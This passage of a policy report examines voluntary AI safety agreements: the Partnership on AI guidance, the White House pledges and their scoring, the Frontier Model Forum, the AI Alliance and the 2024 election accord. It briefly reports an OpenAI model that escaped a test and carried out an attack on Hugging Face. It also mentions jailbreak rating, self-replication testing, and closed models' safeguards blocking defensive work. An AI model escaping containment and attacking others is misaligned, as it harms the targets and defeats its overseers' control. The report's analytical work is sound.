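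More than 40 institutions contributed to the guidance. The working group included staff of Anthropic, Apple, Google, Google DeepMind, IBM, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, along with researchers from institutes and non-profits. Taking part did not commit them to anything, because the Partnership on AI stated that the guidance did not represent the views of individual contributors or their organisations.

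The guidance contains 22 guidelines, and a developer can use the Partnership's website to find out which ones apply. It first chooses a type of model:

- specialised models, such as music generators
- advanced models, such as chatbots and image generators
- frontier models, which go significantly beyond the current state of the art

The developer then chooses a type of release. The weights may be public (open), customers may use the model through an API or hosted service (restricted), the model may stay inside the company (closed), or the developer may release it to demonstrate research. For each guideline, the Partnership lists a minimum and further recommended practices. More guidelines generally apply as models become more capable and more widely available. A specialised model with public weights has 10 guidelines, while a frontier model offered through an API has all 22.

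| Model and release | Outside testing | Monitoring after release |
|---|---|---|
| Specialised, open | No separate guideline | Light monitoring recommended |
| Frontier, closed | Independent red-teamers recommended | No guideline |
| Frontier, research | Access for outside evaluators is part of the minimum | Part of the minimum |
| Frontier, restricted | Outside evaluators and independent red-teamers are part of the minimum | Part of the minimum, along with incident reporting |
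| Frontier, open | No list; the Partnership advises starting with restricted access | No list |

The content of a guideline can also vary with the model and how it is released. The developer of a music generator with public weights needs security that matches the model's low risk. The developer of a frontier model behind an API should adopt comprehensive security standards when development starts, and test whether attackers could leak or manipulate the model. Before research begins, it should also write a "pre-systems card" that sets out how it plans to train and test the model. Some duties are the same for both developers, such as paying the people who prepare their data more than the local living wage.

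The list for closed frontier models is short, presumably because few people can use them. This makes sense if most harm comes from users, but a model that never leaves the company could still cause damage if someone stole it or staff relied on it for important work. Under this list, the company would not have to publish that model's test results.

The Partnership wrote no list for open frontier models. It recommended that developers begin with staged releases and restricted access, and said that open access might become viable once they had demonstrated adequate safeguards. The strictness of the guidance therefore depended largely on whether a model counted as frontier. The Partnership gave GPT-4, ChatGPT, Claude and Llama as examples of the middle category, below frontier. One of its criteria for frontier models, the ability to take actions in the real world, might have covered some products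 already on sale, and it advised developers to choose the higher category when in doubt. But a company could still reasonably conclude from the Partnership's examples that the strictest list did not apply to its current chatbot.

The guidance went beyond common practice in some areas. The Partnership on AI acknowledged that minimum standards for disclosing plans before development and for reporting incidents were still emerging, and that independent auditing remained an unsolved problem. These areas are the best places to look for changes that companies would not have made without the guidance. If a company had begun to publish pre-systems cards, which disclose plans before development, after October 2023, it would probably have taken the idea from the Partnership. An ordinary system card would not count, because developers usually publish it at release, after they have made their decisions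 about training and testing.

#### Later work on open models

Public comments persuaded the Partnership on AI to write more about open models and about companies other than the original developer. In April 2024 it held a workshop with the software platform GitHub, where 50 experts discussed safeguards, according to its report *Balancing Safety and Accessibility for Open Foundation Models*. In November it published expanded checklists as *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2024). The checklist for advanced open models divides the work among the developer, the companies that adapt the model, the websites that host it and the businesses that build applications with it.

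Before release, the model's developer might train a copy to behave as badly as possible, to learn what a hostile user could achieve. A hosting site would set up a process for handling abuse reports, and an application's developer would add filters suited to its purpose. This division of work replaces only some of the control that a provider has over an API. The Partnership on AI concedes that usually only the rights holder or its agent can enforce a licence, and that strict terms may drive users to models with fewer restrictions. People can also avoid watermarks (hidden signals that mark text as AI-made) by running an open model without the software that adds them.

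### Maintenance and use of the guidance

The promised update to the joint recommendations has not appeared. In August 2026, more than four years after publication, OpenAI's website still carried the original text and described it as preliminary. Cohere also kept its own copy online, titled *Best Practices for Deploying Language Models* (2022).

The Partnership on AI (2023) expected to update its guidance in the spring of 2024, but published the revision later. Its work on the guidance then seems to have stopped. The newest entry in the Partnership on AI's *Workstream*, a list of its publications on the subject, dates from 26 November 2024 and discusses what the European Union could learn from the guidance. The Partnership had also planned yearly case examples of how companies applied the guidelines, but none of the six entries is titled as one. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy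 countries, includes the guidance in its catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI, which makes it easier to find but doesn't show that developers follow it.

OpenAI mentions neither document in its changelog entries from November 2022 to October 2025 or in *We’re updating our Usage Policies*, a summary of changes that take effect on 20 November 2026. The guidance may still have had some influence, since companies seldom credit the sources of their policies. The 2026 changes include approval requirements for "model-access intermediaries". These requirements bring back a limited form of approval four years after OpenAI dropped it for ordinary applications.

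## The 2023 pledges to the White House

In 2023 the United States had no law written specifically for frontier models. President Joe Biden's administration wanted binding rules, but because these would take time, it first asked the leading developers for public promises. In May, Biden and Vice President Kamala Harris met the heads of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. On 21 July the administration announced eight commitments by these four companies and by Amazon, Meta and Inflection, a start-up that made the chatbot Pi. Eight more companies signed in September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. The White House said it had consulted 20 other governments while developing the commitments. Apple joined in July 2024, after it announced its Apple Intelligence features.

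### The eight commitments

The table summarises the July text, which the administration published in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023).

| Commitment | What the companies promised | What outsiders can check | What the text leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Red-teaming | Test models, partly with independent experts, for risks such as weapons development, cyberattacks, self-replication and bias | Whether a company reports tests in each listed area | How much testing is enough |
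| 2. Information sharing | Work towards sharing findings on dangerous capabilities and evaded safeguards with companies and governments | Whether a company has joined a suitable forum | What it must share, and how soon |
| 3. Model weight security | Limit access to unreleased weights and watch for insider threats | Very little, unless the company describes its security | How strong the protection must be |
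| 4. Reports of flaws | Offer outsiders bounties, contests or prizes for reporting weaknesses | Whether a programme exists and what its rules cover | Which flaws must qualify |
| 5. Labelling | Mark AI-made sound and images and provide a tool to detect them | Whether the marks and the tool exist | How reliable they must be |
| 6. Public reporting | Publish a report on each significant new model, including safety tests and limitations | Whether each release has such a report | How detailed it must be |
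| 7. Research on societal risks | Study bias and privacy, protect children and empower safety teams | Very little | What counts as protecting or empowering |
| 8. Society's greatest challenges | Support AI work on problems such as cancer and climate change, and help people learn about AI | Very little | How much support is enough |

The commitments on bounties and public reporting are the easiest to test, because this only requires checking whether a programme or report exists. The red-teaming commitment is also fairly specific, since it lists the areas that companies must consider. Commitments 7 and 8 are harder to check because their meaning is open to interpretation.

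None of the eight pledges has a deadline. Within days, the digital rights group EPIC wrote in *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023) that the announcement included no method for holding companies accountable. (The White House Accord of 2026 is meant to fill this gap with outside auditors.) Ee and O’Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, pointed out that the companies had not agreed on how red-teaming results should affect the decision to release a model. A company could therefore find a serious danger, report it publicly and still release the model without breaking its promises on testing or reporting.

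The scope was also narrow. Where a commitment mentioned particular models, the July text covered only those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", giving GPT-4 and Claude 2 as examples of that frontier. This threshold made sense for OpenAI, but a company whose best model was well behind GPT-4 could release several improved versions without reaching it. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), the text for the September signatories, therefore covered any model more powerful than the company's own best one. But it also loosened some duties. Companies had to give attention to the listed risks only "where relevant" to a model's capabilities and use, and they could limit testing and information sharing to what their contracts allowed.

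### How the scoring worked

The most thorough check of the pledges is the study by Wang and colleagues. They scored each company on 30 indicators, giving one point per indicator if documents the company had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what it promised, and zero otherwise.

Each company's score is its points divided by 30. OpenAI scored highest with 25 points (83.3%), and Apple scored lowest with four (13.3%).

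| Commitment | Points available | OpenAI | Apple | Average of 16 companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 3 | 3 | 0 | 35% |
| Information sharing | 4 | 4 | 1 | 53% |
| Model weight security | 3 | 2 | 0 | 17% or 23% |
| Reports of flaws | 2 | 2 | 0 | 34% |
| Labelling | 4 | 4 | 0 | 92% |
| Public reporting | 7 | 5 | 1 | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | 4 | 3 | 2 | 55% |
| Society's greatest challenges | 3 | 2 | 0 | 35% |
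| Total | 30 | 25 | 4 | 53% |

Every indicator has the same weight, so public reporting can add seven points to a company's total and bug bounties only two. These maximums depend on how many separate promises the researchers found in each paragraph, not on how much each promise matters for safety. One of the paper's charts gives the eight commitments equal weight instead. By that method, OpenAI gets 85%, Apple gets 11% and the average falls to 49%. Google and Microsoft swap places, but the overall results are similar.

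The average differs slightly between versions of the paper. It is 53% in the full version's abstract and 52% in the abstract on the publisher's website. The proceedings version has 54% in its abstract and 53.3% in its results.

The two figures for model weight security differ more, apparently because the paper scores Palantir, a maker of data-analysis software, inconsistently. The text lists Palantir among 11 companies that scored zero on this commitment, but the charts give it all three points. The 16 companies could earn a total of 48 points across three indicators. The other companies earned eight, or 17%, the figure in the abstract. Adding Palantir's three makes 11, or 23%, the figure in the results. If the charts are right, only ten companies scored zero. Security is the weakest of the eight commitments under either figure.

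#### Points that say little about effort

Companies got some points almost automatically. Every company got one for belonging to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, a government body. Companies whose main models produced only text got all four labelling points by default. Those four points are worth 13.3%, the same as Apple's entire score. Apple made images with AI and had said it would label them, but the researchers found no evidence that it had started. If Apple had offered only text and otherwise acted the same, it would have scored 26.7%.

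The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places, averaging 74.4% against 40.7% for the other ten companies. Part of this gap comes from the scoring, so it may overstate any effect of membership on conduct. The researchers accepted membership as proof that a company shared information with its rivals and belonged to a forum where members discussed risks. Credit for these two items accounts for at most 6.7 of the 33.7 percentage points between the groups. The Forum's members were also some of the richest developers, with larger safety teams to do the work and write about it.

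### What a test of public documents misses

The study gave OpenAI full marks for red-teaming. Yet Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, published a year after the first signatures, cites a Washington Post report that OpenAI had rushed its internal testing of GPT-4o into a single week. A whistleblower told the Post that staff had planned the launch party before they knew whether the model was safe. The study excluded press reports, so this could not affect OpenAI's score. Including them might not have changed the score, because the indicators cover whether a company tested its models and in which areas, but not how long it spent or whether it acted on the results.

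Bug bounties raise a similar problem. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who assessed AI companies' safety practices, told Transformer that OpenAI's programme excluded problems with its models. He said Google's, Microsoft's and Meta's programmes excluded jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. OpenAI and Microsoft still earned both points for this commitment, and Google and Meta earned one each. OpenAI may have widened its programme in the second half of 2024. Stein-Perlman also thought the promise was so vague that a bounty excluding many flaws arguably complied with it, so the scores and his criticism could both be correct.

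The scorers also had to use their judgement. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for covering every risk listed in the red-teaming commitment. Google missed it because its report did not cover how a model behaves when it uses tools or interacts with other systems. The note explaining Anthropic's point mentions national security, weapons, and trust and safety, but not tool use, so under a stricter reading Anthropic would have missed the point too. Anthropic may well have tested tool use, and another note records that it tested whether its models could replicate themselves.

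Companies' own verdicts would be a worse guide to whether they kept their pledges. Meta claimed to have met the information-sharing commitment by publishing material about its models, but Wang and colleagues rejected this because anyone could read the material. They also gave Salesforce no point for its bug bounty programme, because the company didn't say whether it covered its AI systems.

#### Why Apple scored so low

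Apple signed only five months before the researchers stopped collecting evidence, whereas the first seven companies signed more than 17 months before. Companies need time to set up a bounty programme or write a detailed report. Apple, for example, had announced image labels but had not yet shown that they worked. A late joiner's low score can therefore mean that its work is unfinished rather than that it has broken its pledge.

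Lack of time does not fully explain Apple's score, because work it had published before signing could also earn points. Apple had described its red-teaming in a technical report but left out which risks the tests covered and what they found. It could have corrected these omissions in the five months it had. Its existing bug bounty covered the computing system that ran its AI features but not the AI models.

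### Added effect, commitment by commitment

The scores measure compliance, but the dates of the evidence give some clues to the added effect of individual commitments.

**Red-teaming.** The companies that made the first pledges were already testing their models before release, as the law firm Slaughter and May noted in *Biden makes new deal with leading AI companies*. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, published in March 2023, described tests by outside experts, including one for self-replication. OpenAI had therefore met much of this commitment four months before making it. Cohere earned its only red-teaming point, and Nvidia earned its point for external testing, by taking part in the Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge, a public event held in August 2023, a month before the two companies signed.

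A year after the pledge, Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test for self-replication, although the commitment specifically mentions it. Such tests were not yet common, so the pledge could have had more effect on them. A Meta spokesperson told Transformer that the company tested for autonomous hacking skills, which could be an early sign of the ability to self-replicate. On this evidence, the pledge probably changed little about red-teaming, since companies mostly ran tests they had reason to run anyway and some left out the unfamiliar ones.

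**Bug bounties.** There is stronger evidence that this commitment changed what companies did. In 2023 Google extended its existing bounty programme to attacks specific to generative AI, and Microsoft launched a bounty for AI. Anthropic and Adobe had widened their programmes to cover AI systems by the end of 2024. Paying outsiders to find faults in a model was not yet routine, and the companies had promised to do it. However, Microsoft described its bounty in a document it prepared for the UK's AI safety summit, which gave companies another reason to show progress that autumn. Eight of the 16 companies also earned no points for this commitment, so any effect was far from universal.

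**System cards and other public reports.** All 16 companies described what their models could do. Wang and colleagues attribute this to market forces, since describing a model's abilities also advertises it. Only five companies published safety evaluations that met the researchers' standard, and only five published results of their adversarial testing. Cohere, IBM and Microsoft did not receive the point for safety evaluations because they reported nothing on severe risks such as chemical or biological weapons. A strong pledge should have made the most difference to the disclosure of safety findings, which does little to sell a model and may embarrass its maker. OpenAI had published such information before it signed, and most of the others had still published little 15 months or more after signing.

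**Information sharing.** The founders of the Frontier Model Forum launched it five days after the July announcement. Setting up a new organisation takes longer than that, so they must have been planning it before they made the pledge public. The pledge may have sped up their work or affected the Forum's aims, but it could also have been written to fit their existing plan. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing information with government, which they earned by giving the US AI Safety Institute access to their models. The institute did not exist in July 2023, and its creation explains the access agreements at least as well as the pledge does.

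**Model weight security.** Developers have a strong commercial reason to protect unreleased weights, which can cost a great deal to produce. After the May 2023 meeting, the leading companies also asked the White House for another on cybersecurity threats, and the government briefed them on such threats before they signed. The pledge would add to this protection only if it led companies to adopt stronger measures than they would for their own sake, and those are the measures they are least likely to publish.

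**Societal risks and great challenges.** Most of these promises cover work that large technology companies did anyway, such as privacy research and training courses. Meta earned two of its points with a climate research partnership and a free course on deep learning, but the sources for both date from 2022, before the pledge, so those points cannot reflect it. No company got the point for helping citizens understand AI, because the researchers looked for a lasting programme open to the public and found none. Labelling had its own industry standards, and other agreements addressed it more directly.

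Overall, the evidence suggests that the pledges had a modest effect, most clearly on bug bounties. The Benton Institute's *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What’s changed?*, a digest of an MIT Technology Review article, similarly reports that companies did more red-teaming and watermarking, but finds it unclear what the commitments had changed.

### A step towards regulation or a substitute for it?

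The administration presented the pledges as temporary. It called them "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations" in the July document and a bridge to government action in September. Supporters thought the pledges could help legislators. The law firm DWT suggested in *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023) that officials might use them as a framework for later rules. Several people told Transformer that voluntary promises were faster and more flexible than legislation, and let policymakers see prototypes of possible policies at work. Congress could learn, for example, that a bounty programme was useless before requiring one from everybody.

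Others feared that the promises would reduce the pressure on Congress to regulate. *AI firms agree to voluntary guidelines* argues that growing calls for regulation gave companies "ample incentive to accept voluntary limits while trying to shape forthcoming mandates". A company that helps to write a loose promise can later argue that a law should go no further, or that the industry has already acted and no law is needed. Ee and O'Brien left open whether the pledges would help or hinder regulation. Paul Scharre of the think tank CNAS called them a valuable first step but insisted that binding regulation had to follow (CNAS, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023).

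Events at first favoured the supporters. In October 2023 Biden signed an executive order that made part of the red-teaming promise mandatory by requiring developers of the most powerful models to report their safety test results to the government. However, the administration was already working on the order when the second group signed in September, so it might have included the same requirement without any pledges. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which left the pledges in place but without the federal rules that were meant to follow them.

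Congress passed no general law on frontier models in the year after the first companies signed. This fits the fear that the pledges would displace legislation, but it is weak evidence for it, because Congress might have done no more if the companies had promised nothing. Stronger evidence would be a bill that legislators dropped because they thought the pledges were enough. The first year does show that the promises could not replace a law by themselves. In the University of Michigan School of Information's *Tech companies nowhere near developing safe and trustworthy AI*, Merve Hickok, who teaches at the university, saw some good practices but said companies were "nowhere near where we need them to be" on governance and the protection of rights.

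### The G7 code and the OECD reporting scheme

Other governments were working on similar promises. In October 2023 the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, published a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI systems. The code came out of the Hiroshima Process, a series of talks that Japan led as the group's chair. The White House described its own commitments as complementary to that process. The code's 11 commitments cover subjects including risk management, data protection, technical standards and public reporting. Like the American pledges, they include protecting model weights.

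Wang and colleagues point out that companies signed the White House commitments individually but did not sign the G7 code that way. This makes compliance with the code harder to judge. A company that hasn't signed can't be accused of breaking a promise, and it can praise the code without saying which parts it follows. But a code that belongs to no single government is easier for developers in different countries to use, and Wang and her co-authors thought it might become the basis for a global agreement.

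The OECD opened a voluntary reporting scheme for the G7 code in February 2025. Developers answer a common set of questions about how they identify risks and how they test and protect their systems, and the OECD publishes the answers. The scheme partly makes up for the missing signatures, because participating companies must describe their practices in public. It also resembles the standard transparency report that Wang and colleagues recommend for future pledges. Before the scheme opened, Anthropic set up a web page that listed its commitments, including those to the White House and under the G7 code, and what it had done about each.

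The OECD reports ask companies the same questions, which makes the companies easier to compare, and repeated reports could show when a company adds or drops a safeguard. But the companies are still reporting on themselves. Researchers found that Meta's and Salesforce's claims about the White House commitments did not match the text, and readers of the OECD reports would need to check the companies' answers in a similar way.

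## The Frontier Model Forum and the AI Alliance

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum on 26 July 2023, days after making their pledges to the White House. That December, IBM and Meta launched the AI Alliance, a much larger group that promotes open development, in which developers publish model weights, code or data for anyone to use. *Meta and IBM's new AI Alliance wants to redefine the 'open' debate* (Lazzaro, 2023) described an industry split into camps over openness. The two groups' memberships and later work only partly fit that description.

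### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic and the other three founding companies set four objectives in their founding announcement (Anthropic, 2023). The Forum has kept three of them in some form. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission*, it identifies best practices and supports standards, advances the science of AI safety and security, and helps companies, governments, academics and civil society share information. It no longer lists the fourth objective, supporting uses of AI against problems such as climate change and cancer. Its main concern is now severe harm to the public, including from biological weapons and advanced cyberattacks.

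The Forum also changed its definition of a frontier model. In 2023 the founders defined frontier models as those more capable than the most advanced existing models, which, taken literally, excluded every model already on sale. The Forum now includes any general-purpose model that outperforms every other model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months. A model released in October 2026 can therefore qualify by outperforming the best models in wide use in October 2025, even if a rival has since released a better one.

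Amazon and Meta joined the Frontier Model Forum on 20 May 2024. The Forum required both to show that they were building or deploying frontier models and had a record of building in safety measures. Its fuller criteria, set out in *Membership*, include publishing guidelines for assessing and reducing risks, and having safety reviews that can delay or suspend a release. Members must also support outside research and commit to at least three years of funding. The criteria are conditions of entry and include no procedure for checking members later or expelling them.

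Members' fees pay for the Forum. Its operating revenue was $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025, according to the Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025). The 2025 figure averages $500,000 for each of the six companies. The Forum's founders and several philanthropic donors also funded the AI Safety Fund, a $12 million research grant programme that the Forum manages.

Each company has one representative on the board. The founders also promised an advisory board with a range of backgrounds and perspectives, but the Forum mentions none in its annual report or its description of its governance. Outside groups therefore seem to have less say in the Forum than in the Partnership on AI, where they were promised half the seats.

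#### Publications and their effect

By the end of July 2026 the Forum had published 18 issue briefs and five technical reports, according to its *Publications* list. Most cover how to test for dangerous capabilities, set limits and secure models. One brief from March 2025 sorts the results of biological safety tests by whether a company should publish them, show them only to trusted experts or keep them private.

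More recently, the Forum developed a method for rating jailbreaks that could help someone carry out a cyberattack. Assessors score how much capability a jailbreak adds, how wide a range it unlocks, and how easy it is to use and to discover. For example, a prompt that anyone can paste in to get working attack code should rate far above one that takes an expert weeks to find and produces only textbook material. Without a common scale, two companies could rate the same jailbreak differently and spend their time on less serious faults. Version 1.0 is open for comment until 21 December 2026, according to the Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*. The Forum still has to test whether different assessors reach similar ratings.

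These publications do not make clear whether any member changed a test or delayed a model. For example, the Forum's brief on biosafety thresholds describes an "emerging industry consensus", which the companies might have reached without the Forum. The entry criteria gave Amazon and Meta a reason to put their safety practices in writing. But both companies also signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024, which required them to publish safety frameworks, so the Forum was not their only reason for what they published afterwards.

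The case that the Forum made a difference is stronger for information sharing, since its members signed a joint agreement in March 2025 that they could hardly have made separately. At the launch, Futurism called the Forum mostly symbolic because no government could enforce its rules. This fairly described the Forum's power over its members, but companies can find even an unenforceable agreement useful.

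### The AI Alliance

The AI Alliance began with more than 50 founding members and collaborators, including the chip designers AMD and Intel, the model developers Stability AI and Sakana AI, NASA, the physics laboratory CERN, and universities such as Yale and the University of Tokyo. The largest sellers of closed models were missing. Maginative's *IBM and Meta Form The AI Alliance* lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon among those absent.

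The AI Alliance set out six objectives in its launch statement: to build tests and a catalogue of vetted safety tools, support open models in many languages, improve software for AI chips, train people, inform the public and policymakers, and encourage safe open development. Members would form working groups on these subjects under a governing board and a technical committee. The Forum had safety conditions for its members, but the Alliance's statement contained none like them.

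The Alliance now has more than 200 member organisations in 29 countries and works through both a research non-profit and a trade association, according to a Japanese-language release from the AI Alliance (2026). In late summer 2026 the non-profit was still waiting for the American tax authorities to recognise it as a charity. The Alliance uses the association's dues for policy work, including lobbying. The Frontier Model Forum, by contrast, has a policy against lobbying, though it sends comments to government agencies. IBM still has a prominent role in the Alliance, since the chairman, Anthony Annunziata, is also IBM's director of AI open innovation.

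In April 2026, the Alliance launched Tapestry, its main project, to help institutions and countries train a powerful open model together (AI Alliance, 2026). Participants would improve a shared model while keeping control of their data, and could then adapt the model to their own languages, laws and needs. A national library, for instance, could contribute to the training without handing its archive to a foreign company.

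About 30 researchers and partners met in Paris in May to plan the work. According to the Alliance's *Project Tapestry*, they produced an initial architecture and began work on a data catalogue and on combining model changes from different places. The Alliance reported completing its first milestone on 1 September.

Members were developing open models before the Alliance existed. In the launch statement, the founders listed Llama 2 and the image generator Stable Diffusion as their own creations, so the Alliance cannot have caused either release. Tapestry is more likely to achieve something that would not have happened otherwise, because most participants could not afford to train such a model alone. However, it has only a plan and a first milestone so far, not a model that can compete with those of the largest companies.

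### The dispute over open models

Supporters of the Forum argue that developers of the most capable models need common methods and a way to share information about the models' dangers with each other and the government. These companies are usually the first to learn what their models can do and how the safeguards fail, but one company working alone may miss a risk that another has already found. Meserole (2026), in *Testimony of Chris Meserole*, told a committee of the US House of Representatives that he had become the Forum's director because more powerful models would require trusted channels for this information.

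The Alliance's supporters argue that open development lets more people find and fix faults. Outside researchers can test a downloaded model as often as they like, examine its internal workings and try new safeguards without the developer's permission. Supporters also worry about who controls the technology. The computer scientist Yann LeCun, who became the Alliance's chief science adviser in April 2026, said at Tapestry's launch that AI should not be "controlled by a handful of private entities". A business that depends on a closed model must accept the provider's prices and rules, but it can keep running a downloaded model even if the developer changes its mind about releasing it.

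The Alliance acknowledges that even when the weights are published, the original developer usually still chooses the training data and the model's objectives. Tapestry is meant to spread these decisions among more institutions.

Critics reply that attackers get the same access as researchers. Attackers can retrain a downloaded model to remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall copies after someone finds a fault. Meserole warned Congress about distillation, in which a company trains one model on another's outputs. The copy can gain the original's capabilities without its safeguards, and if the company publishes the copy, criminals can use it without restriction. Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* similarly argues that the Chinese practice of releasing weights risks spreading dangerous capabilities.

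A breach at Hugging Face in July 2026 gave supporters of open models a useful example. The company tried to analyse the attack with closed frontier models, but their safeguards blocked the work, so it used GLM 5.2, an open model from the Chinese developer Z.ai. SiliconANGLE's *Tech industry leaders join to form Open Secure AI Alliance* (2026) reports that OpenAI later revealed one of its own models had escaped from a test and carried out the attack. The case shows that restrictions meant to stop attackers can also stop defenders. It is weaker evidence about whether developers should publish their most capable models, because the attack came from a developer's own test, not from a customer or someone who had downloaded the weights. A closed provider could also have solved Hugging Face's problem by loosening restrictions for verified defenders.

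Much of the disagreement therefore depends on what is already available. Publishing a model's weights could do lasting harm if the model would give attackers a capability they cannot get elsewhere. But withholding the weights offers little protection if an equally capable model is already free to download, and it leaves defenders with less choice.

### Meta and IBM on both sides

Meta joined the Forum less than six months after helping to launch the Alliance and was still a Forum member in June 2026. The two memberships are compatible because neither body requires a company to publish or withhold its weights. When the Alliance began, Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global affairs, said it would help members make progress "whether models are shared openly or not".

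Meta's releases in 2026 also suggest that it decides case by case. On 10 August, International Business Times' *Meta Shares Rise After Open Sourcing a Powerful AI* (2026) reported that the company would open-source Muse Spark 1.2, one of its most powerful models. The announcement implies that the model was not yet open, so Meta had not been following a rule of publishing everything at once. The newspaper presented the decision as a way to compete with Chinese models, a commercial reason that could lead Meta to keep a different product closed. Meta's membership in both the Forum and the Alliance left it free to open one powerful model and withhold the next.

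IBM never joined the Forum, but it signed the White House pledges in September 2023, three months before it launched the Alliance. It agreed to red-teaming and to protecting model weights, as all six of the Forum's current members had done in July. Stability AI, another Alliance founder, signed on the same day as IBM. Both companies could sign and still support open models because the security pledge covered only unreleased weights.

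The Forum's founders had also said they would look for ways to work with the Partnership on AI and MLCommons, a group that develops tests for AI systems. Both were later among the Alliance's founding members and collaborators. The Forum and the Alliance compete for influence over policy, but the companies behind them cooperate in several other groups.

| Company | Frontier Model Forum member | AI Alliance founder | Coalition for Secure AI founder | On founding board of Shared AI License Foundation |
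|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Anthropic | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| IBM | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Microsoft | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | No | Yes | No |

Members of the Shared AI License Foundation (2026) let one another use their patents on foundation models, which lowers their risk of lawsuits. A sharper division appeared in July 2026, when Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance to give defenders open security tools. IBM and Hugging Face joined. OpenAI and Anthropic stayed out, but Microsoft, a founder of the Forum, took part (Sweezy, 2026, *NVIDIA Rallies Major Tech Giants For Open Secure AI Alliance*).

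### Two coalitions across the divide

The Coalition for Secure AI began in July 2024 under OASIS Open, a technical standards organisation. Its working groups produce guidance and tools for securing AI software, preparing security teams for new kinds of attack, and managing security risks. Developers of open and closed models both need to protect their systems from tampering, so they can work together on this without agreeing on whether to release model weights.

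The Linux Foundation, which hosts many open-source software projects, set up the Agentic AI Foundation in December 2025 to oversee shared software and protocols for AI agents. These include Anthropic's Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect a model to outside tools and data. If five companies sell AI agents and 100 companies make tools for them, developers must write 500 connections to link every pair separately. With a common protocol, each company adapts its product once, for a total of 105 adaptations.

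This saving has attracted members quickly. The Agentic AI Foundation (2026) had 146 members in February and, according to EconoTimes' *Agentic AI Foundation Reaches 305 Members as Quarterly Counts Diverge* (2026), 305 by October. Huawei and Ant Group are among them, so the foundation is a partial answer to Clark's question about where Chinese and American companies could meet after Baidu left the Partnership on AI. But the companies meet there mainly to make their products work together, and the foundation does not require them to discuss dangerous capabilities.

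Outsiders can check more easily whether companies use a protocol than whether they follow security advice. A customer can see whether an agent connects to a tool, but usually not whether its developer protects training data as the Coalition for Secure AI recommends. The coalition has clearly led rivals to write guidance together, but any effect on their internal security is much harder to establish.

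OpenAI and Google said in the spring of 2025, before the Agentic AI Foundation was formed, that they would support the Model Context Protocol, so the protocol's wide use does not prove that the foundation changed its members' conduct either. The foundation's clearest effect is on ownership. Anthropic handed the protocol to a neutral body, and rivals can now build on it with less fear that Anthropic will change it to suit itself.

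## Agreements against a single harm

Pledges like the White House commitments cover so many subjects that a company can keep some parts and neglect others. An agreement about one harm might work better, because companies know what they are trying to prevent and outsiders know what to look for. Three cases test this idea: an accord on deceptive AI content in elections, a set of principles on child sexual abuse material, and shared methods of recording where an image or video came from. The election accord expired after less than a year. The child-safety principles lasted longer, but they concern conduct that was already largely illegal. Developers adopted the recording methods widely, but the methods also depend on social media platforms, which have done much less.

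### The election accord of 2024

On 16 February 2024, at the Munich Security Conference, 20 companies announced an accord on AI in elections. More than four billion people in over 40 countries could vote that year. In January, New Hampshire voters had received automated calls that used a clone of President Biden's voice to discourage them from voting in the state's primary.

Seven more companies signed later, bringing the total to 27. The signatories included model developers (Adobe, Amazon, Anthropic, ElevenLabs, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, LG AI Research, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Stability AI) and online platforms (GitHub, LinkedIn, Snap, TikTok and X). The other ten mostly sold security, detection or business products: Arm, Gen, Intuit, McAfee, NetApp, Nota, TrendMicro, TrueMedia, Truepic and Zefr. Midjourney, which makes a popular image generator, did not sign.

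The eight commitments in the Munich Security Conference's *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* (2024) leave companies a lot of discretion.

| Commitment | How the text limits it |
|---|---|
| 1. Develop technology to identify AI-made content | Companies are "working toward" machine-readable marks, "as appropriate" |
| 2. Assess models for election risks | Research models and models mainly for businesses are exempt |
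| 3. Detect deceptive content on their platforms | Companies are "seeking to detect" it |
| 4. Deal with the content they detect | Companies are "seeking to appropriately address" it, with no duty to remove or label it |
| 5. Help one another respond | Companies share best practices but only explore ways to share tools |
| 6. Tell the public what they do | No set format or date |
| 7. Consult civil society and experts | Existing meetings and channels are enough |
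| 8. Educate the public | Several examples, none of them compulsory |

The accord covered audio, video and images but not text. This was a large gap, because text was "the most available technology at the time", OpenAI's head of civic and strategic risk later told Myers (*Tech giants try to stem flow of US midterm election disinformation*). The accord's loose wording probably helped attract so many different companies, according to PBS's *Tech giants sign voluntary accord to combat election deepfakes generated with AI* (2024).

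Many signatories had also announced relevant measures before they signed. *Tech giants pledge action against deceptive AI in elections* (Michigan Public, 2024) reported that Meta, TikTok and Google already required users to disclose realistic AI-made content, and that OpenAI already banned the use of its tools for political campaigning. These measures count towards compliance with the accord, but they are not effects of it.

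#### What the companies reported

The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, assessed the signatories a year later in *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025). Companies had three chances to report their progress: a letter from Senator Mark Warner in May 2024, an update for the accord's website in September, and a request from the Brennan Center in December. The center rated whether each answer met, partly met or did not meet each commitment, and accepted the companies' claims without checking them.

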